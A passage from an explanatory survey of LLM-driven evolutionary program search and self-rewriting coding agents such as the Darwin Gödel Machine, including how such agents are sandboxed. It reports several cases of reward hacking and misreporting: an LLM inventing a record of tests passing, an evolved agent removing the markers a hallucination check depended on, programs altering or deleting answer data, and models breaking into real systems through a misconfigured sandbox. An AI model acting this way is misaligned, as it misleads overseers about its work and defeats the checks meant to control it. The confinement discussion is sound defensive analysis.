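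### One parent or a population

Even if an LLM benefits from building on earlier work, it may need only the best earlier program. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested a greedy search that keeps only the current program. The LLM writes 512 edited versions of it, the evaluator scores them, and the best one replaces the current program if it scores at least as high.

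With a 20-billion-parameter model, this approach reached 2.63598 on circle packing after 14 rounds, or about 7,200 programs, slightly above AlphaEvolve's result. It also slightly beat AlphaEvolve's first result on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem. On a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, it did no better than repeatedly editing the original program, and both fell short of AlphaEvolve. Beck and colleagues thought this was partly because the starting program searched only among numbers below 250, while the best known solutions use numbers in the millions.

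On the Erdős problem, the researchers tried adding several high-scoring parents, parents chosen to differ from each other, and separate subpopulations. None of these improved the result, and most made it worse. The researchers compared methods by the number of programs and ran each only three times, so they could have missed small benefits.

In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, with more than 3.1 million LLM outputs. They rebuilt OpenEvolve one component at a time, starting from greedy search, and did the same with a system based on tree search. This gave 30 versions, which they tested on 12 combinations of four LLMs and three mathematical problems. To measure how much results vary by chance, they ran greedy search 30 or 100 times on each combination.

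No version was reliably better than greedy search across the 12 combinations. The most promising one edited a random earlier program 20% of the time and the best program otherwise. Its advantage was statistically significant before the researchers corrected for testing 30 versions, but not after. Full OpenEvolve, with its islands and MAP-Elites archive, ranked last. With five runs per version on each combination, the study could have missed modest improvements, but its results don't support the idea that adding more of these mechanisms generally helps.

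The results on Heilbronn were less uniform, and whether exploration helped depended on which LLM edited the programs. For both of the larger models, occasionally going back to edit an earlier program improved the best result, and one of them also did better with full OpenEvolve. For one of the smaller models, however, greedy search did much better than the alternatives did on average.

Separate runs are another way to keep a search diverse, because they act as islands that never exchange members. In their companion paper, Oved and colleagues studied how best to divide a budget between more runs and longer ones. On a task of scheduling LLM servers, with a budget of about 800 proposals, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 proposals, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. The ranking of systems also changed with the number of runs. On planning data transfers, EvoX was the worst of the three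 systems after one run each and the best after 40. Many published comparisons use between one and three runs, so their reported winners may be wrong.

Gupta and colleagues found a practical way to choose a search method without knowing in advance which kind suits the problem. They simulated starting 12 runs with different versions of the search and stopping the weaker ones at three checkpoints until one remained. The average final score was 85.75%, slightly higher than the 84.35% from five full runs of greedy search on the same budget.

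### Why greedy search does so well

In most of these experiments with LLMs, following the score worked as well as anything else, whereas in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze it was no better than choosing parents at random. The simplest explanation is that the LLM tasks are not deceptive. Greedy search should get stuck on a deceptive task, but it reached or approached record results on several of the LLM tasks.

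Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, recorded up to 2,000 programs per run on six tasks and treated two programs as neighbours if an LLM had made one from the other. On the routing and packing tasks, the landscapes were rugged, with many local optima, but these had similar scores. On most of those tasks, about 80% of the programs fell in the best fifth of the range of scores. Getting stuck does little harm in such a landscape, because most local optima are nearly as good as the best one.

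The exception was symbolic regression, the kind of problem in the hand-worked example at the start. There, 98% of the programs were far from the best, because a small change to a formula often changes its output a lot. Independent sampling should do badly on such a task, although Liu and colleagues did not test that. They also mapped only programs that an evolutionary search had explored, which makes good programs look more common than they are. They used old LLMs, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

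Another explanation is that the LLM's knowledge lets it get past local optima, such as the one in the four-bit trap. This fits three results. Expert hints improved circle packing, inheritance added nothing on tasks the LLM could already do, and inheritance produced large gains when Yang and Shi withheld the rules.

These two explanations are hard to separate, because a task may be deceptive for random mutation but easy for an LLM. None of these studies ran greedy search with random mutation on the same tasks, which would help separate them. If that search also did well, the tasks would be easy for almost any search, but if it got stuck where the LLM did not, the LLM's knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

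Evolution had its clearest advantage on Heilbronn. Oved and colleagues think this problem offers a long series of small improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing gains. Greedy search could follow such a series too, so deception may not explain evolution's advantage here either. But Gupta and colleagues' larger models also did better when they sometimes went back to earlier programs, which suggests there are some dead ends.

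The third possibility is that the programs in these searches are too similar to test whether diversity helps. If an LLM keeps producing the same few structures, an archive fills with near-copies, and choosing among them is little different from always editing the best. Gurkan and colleagues' chains and Sakarvadia and colleagues' finding that programs become more alike during a run both make this plausible. In that case, islands and archives would have failed because the LLM gave them too little variety. Someone could test this by using an instruction that produces many structures, such as the one asking for exploratory modifications, and comparing greedy search with an archive that sorts programs by their behaviour.

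## The Darwin Gödel Machine: confining agents that rewrite their own code

In the searches described so far, the program that evolves is separate from the software that changes it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed this separation in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with a simple coding agent, had it rewrite its own code, tested each new version on programming tasks, and kept the working versions as possible parents of later versions.

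The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

### An agent as the thing that evolves

The agent consists of an LLM, which stays the same throughout, and the Python code around it. This code gives the LLM its instructions and tools and decides what to do with its answers. Only the code evolves. The first agent had two tools. One ran shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and the other could display or overwrite whole files. The search repeats these steps:

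1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second LLM reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more.
5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

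A parent's chance of selection is proportional to

```
1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + number of working children)
```

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12. The search is therefore slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent, and every agent keeps a nonzero chance of being picked.

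Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 changes, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

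### What the archive and self-modification added

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the search with parts removed. The Polyglot figures here come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
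| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, one bad change damages every later agent, because the damaged agent has to make the next change. The third row shows what self-modification added. The first agent could improve others for a while, but progress soon slowed. Zhang and colleagues argue that getting better at programming also makes an agent better at changing itself, since that is a programming task.

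The second row differs from most results in the previous section, where greedy search did as well as anything else. One possible reason is that some changes to an agent help only after later changes. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, much like the harmful mutations that preceded EQU in Avida. But the scores are noisy, so one or both of these dips may be due to chance.

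The comparisons have other weaknesses. The full system's lead on Polyglot is probably not luck, since three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but there is no similar check for SWE-bench, where one run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The versions without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000 each, so the budgets weren't equal.

The best Polyglot agent also scored about seven points lower on the full benchmark than on the tasks used in the search, while the first agent scored about the same on both. As with AlphaEvolve's probes, luck may explain part of the drop, and some of the changes may have suited only the search tasks.

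The SWE-bench agent's improvements carried over to a newer LLM. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion from Polyglot, but the gains there with two other LLMs were only about one percentage point.

### Successors

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changed how the search picks parents by judging an agent on its descendants' scores as well as its own. If an agent solved 3 of 10 tasks and its two children solved 7 and 8 of 10, the family's record is 18 of 30. A mediocre agent with successful descendants is therefore a good candidate for further changes, which makes it a stepping stone in the sense used earlier. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports a score of 56.7% for this system on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel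 Machine, a difference equivalent to two tasks out of 60.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, changed what the agent sees before it edits its own code. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. Their system can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. When shown another agent's attempt, it looks for what that agent did differently and adapts that to its own code rather than copying the other agent's code.

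Both methods in the table started from the same agent, used the same LLM, and had the same number of tests and changes. The last two rows give results for agents evolved on Polyglot and then tested on tasks that the search had not used.

| Benchmark | First agent | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
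| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

These scores are much higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's mainly because the LLM was better. The first agent solved 68.3% of the SWE-bench tasks before any evolution. The differences between the methods are also uncertain. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison with other agents, the Polyglot score fell to 74.6%, below that of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither kind of comparison. Either the two kinds of comparison work only together, or results vary by several points from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for only a few repeated runs.

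A third successor, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lets the agent also edit the code for the step that proposes improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote that step and designed it for programming tasks. The researchers ran each version five times on tasks that included predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot.

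The best agents predicted 71% of the conference decisions correctly, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The first agent had scored zero, but only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning to format them correctly. The typical run stayed at zero when there was no archive or when the first agent made all the changes.

The agents also wrote tools for recording which changes had helped. To test whether such improvements were useful elsewhere, the researchers moved the evolved improvement procedure to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Starting from the original grader, it had produced graders that were right 62% of the time after 50 changes, while the original procedure typically produced graders that scored zero. But the advantage had nearly disappeared after 200 changes, when searches starting from the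 original agent reached 61% and those starting from transferred agents reached 64%. Progress in all these experiments levelled off within a few hundred changes.

### Defeating the check

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep programs from affecting the rest of the computer. They limited the agents' running time and network access, and restricted the project to improving programming agents. The archive recorded each agent's parent and every change to its code, so people could trace where a feature came from. The researchers reported no harmful or malicious behaviour and did not use the agents for real work.

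In one experiment, the LLM sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never used, a problem the sandbox was not designed to prevent. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the LLM once invented a record of tests passing. The record stayed in the text the agent was working from, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

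Zhang and colleagues then ran a separate search to fix this fault. The agent's code put markers around genuine tool output. When the LLM invented output, it tended to copy the markers, so markers in the LLM's own text were a sign of invented output. Agents scored between 0 and 2, depending on how well they avoided inventing output and whether they used real tools.

After several changes, one agent legitimately reached a score of 1.67. Another got a perfect score after only two changes because its new code no longer produced the markers, which the instructions had told it not to change. The LLM could still invent output, but the check could no longer detect it.

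The change looks like routine cleanup because it replaces the markers with a different way of recording tool use. The record does not show whether the LLM was trying to defeat the check, but the search would have rewarded the change either way. GenProg had similarly rewarded programs that deleted the answer files.

The researchers had hidden the code that looked for markers, and they found that agents defeated the check more often when they could see that code. But hiding it was not enough, because the code that produced the markers was still part of the agent. A check is safer if everything it relies on is outside the code that evolves. The hyperagent experiments kept the evaluator and its data outside that code, although Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent can still exploit a weakness in an evaluator it cannot change.

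Sakana AI says the record of changes made the fault easy to find. That worked for an agent two changes removed from the original. Finding a fault would be harder with thousands of agents or with code too complicated to follow, and a record helps only if someone reads it before the agent is used.

### Tierra's computer and the sandbox

Ray's Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine both run evolving programs inside a boundary, but the boundaries are very different.

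| | Tierra on one machine | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What the program runs on | A simulated processor | An ordinary computer, inside a sandbox |
| Languages | One, with 32 instructions, made for Tierra | Python, shell commands and other common languages |
| What it can reach | Tierra's own memory | Files, software packages, an LLM and a limited network |
| Surrounding software | The simulator does not evolve | Parent selection and benchmarks are fixed, but the agent's tools, instructions and record-keeping can change |
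| What the source of variation knows about the outside world | Nothing | Much of what people have written about computers |

The properties in the first two rows determine what happens if the boundary fails. Tierra's programs would need translation to run on a real computer, but an agent's Python and shell commands would work just as well outside the sandbox. About half of the agents produced on SWE-bench could still edit code and thus produce further agents, so we can't rely on Ray's argument that mutated machine code is too brittle to evolve for protection.

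The agents need more access than Tierra's programs because repairing a software project means reading files, running tests and installing packages. An agent also has to call an LLM, and if that LLM runs on another company's servers, some traffic must leave the sandbox. Liu and colleagues set stricter limits, running their agents in containers with no network access and no permission to change the host computer's files.

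Restricting the network also protects the benchmark. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and the solutions are often public too, so an agent with full internet access might raise its score by looking them up.

Tierra's network version crashed and flooded connections even though the software surrounding its evolving programs was fixed. Less of the software is fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and people have to decide which parts the agents may rewrite. In one hyperagent experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Average scores were 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the agents' own rules and 0.53 with the rule people had written. The differences were not statistically significant, but they give no reason to let agents rewrite that rule.

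Tierra's mutations could find a fault in the simulator only by chance. An LLM is trained on text about operating systems, networks and software testing, so it may be able to identify the software around it and that software's common weaknesses. Unlike a random mutation, it can also follow instructions, but the agent that removed the markers shows that instructions are not a reliable way to confine an agent.

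In one respect the agents are easier to confine than Tierra's programs, because selection does not reward them for copying themselves. A fixed program outside the agents chooses the parents and stores the children, so selection would favour an agent that copied itself to another computer only if doing so also helped with the tasks.

According to its description, the Darwin Gödel Machine's shell tool has no internet access, but that is true only if someone has set up the network correctly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after a misconfiguration left their test environment connected to the internet, although their instructions said it was not. The tests were of cybersecurity, not algorithm discovery, and the models had been asked to attack a target. Anthropic believes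 that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also faulted the models for recklessness and for discounting evidence that the systems were real.

### Small functions and agents with tools

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) distinguishes systems in which an LLM only mutates programs from those in which an agent rewrites its own method for making improvements. This distinction matters less for confinement than what the evolved program needs in order to do its job.

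AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs takes a few numbers about each job and machine and returns one number, so it doesn't need files, a network or a shell. A designer could run such a function in a small language that offers only arithmetic and comparisons, which would confine it in much the same way as Tierra confined its programs. But researchers usually evolve these functions in ordinary Python, which can do far more than the task requires. This let a FunSearch program alter the memory that held the correct answer. A restricted language would have prevented this, but it would also rule out some useful programs, such as those that need a numerical library.

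A software-repair agent cannot work under such limits, because it has to run commands and change files. Its designers can remove the access it doesn't need, but it could still do damage with the rest if the sandbox failed.

Some recent discovery systems need both kinds of confinement. In AgenticEvolve and Vesper, an agent with tools writes the evolving program, which can be a short function. Restricting the finished function does not restrict the agent. Designers can keep the agent away from the evaluator's data, as AgenticEvolve does, and also run the function under much tighter limits than the agent.
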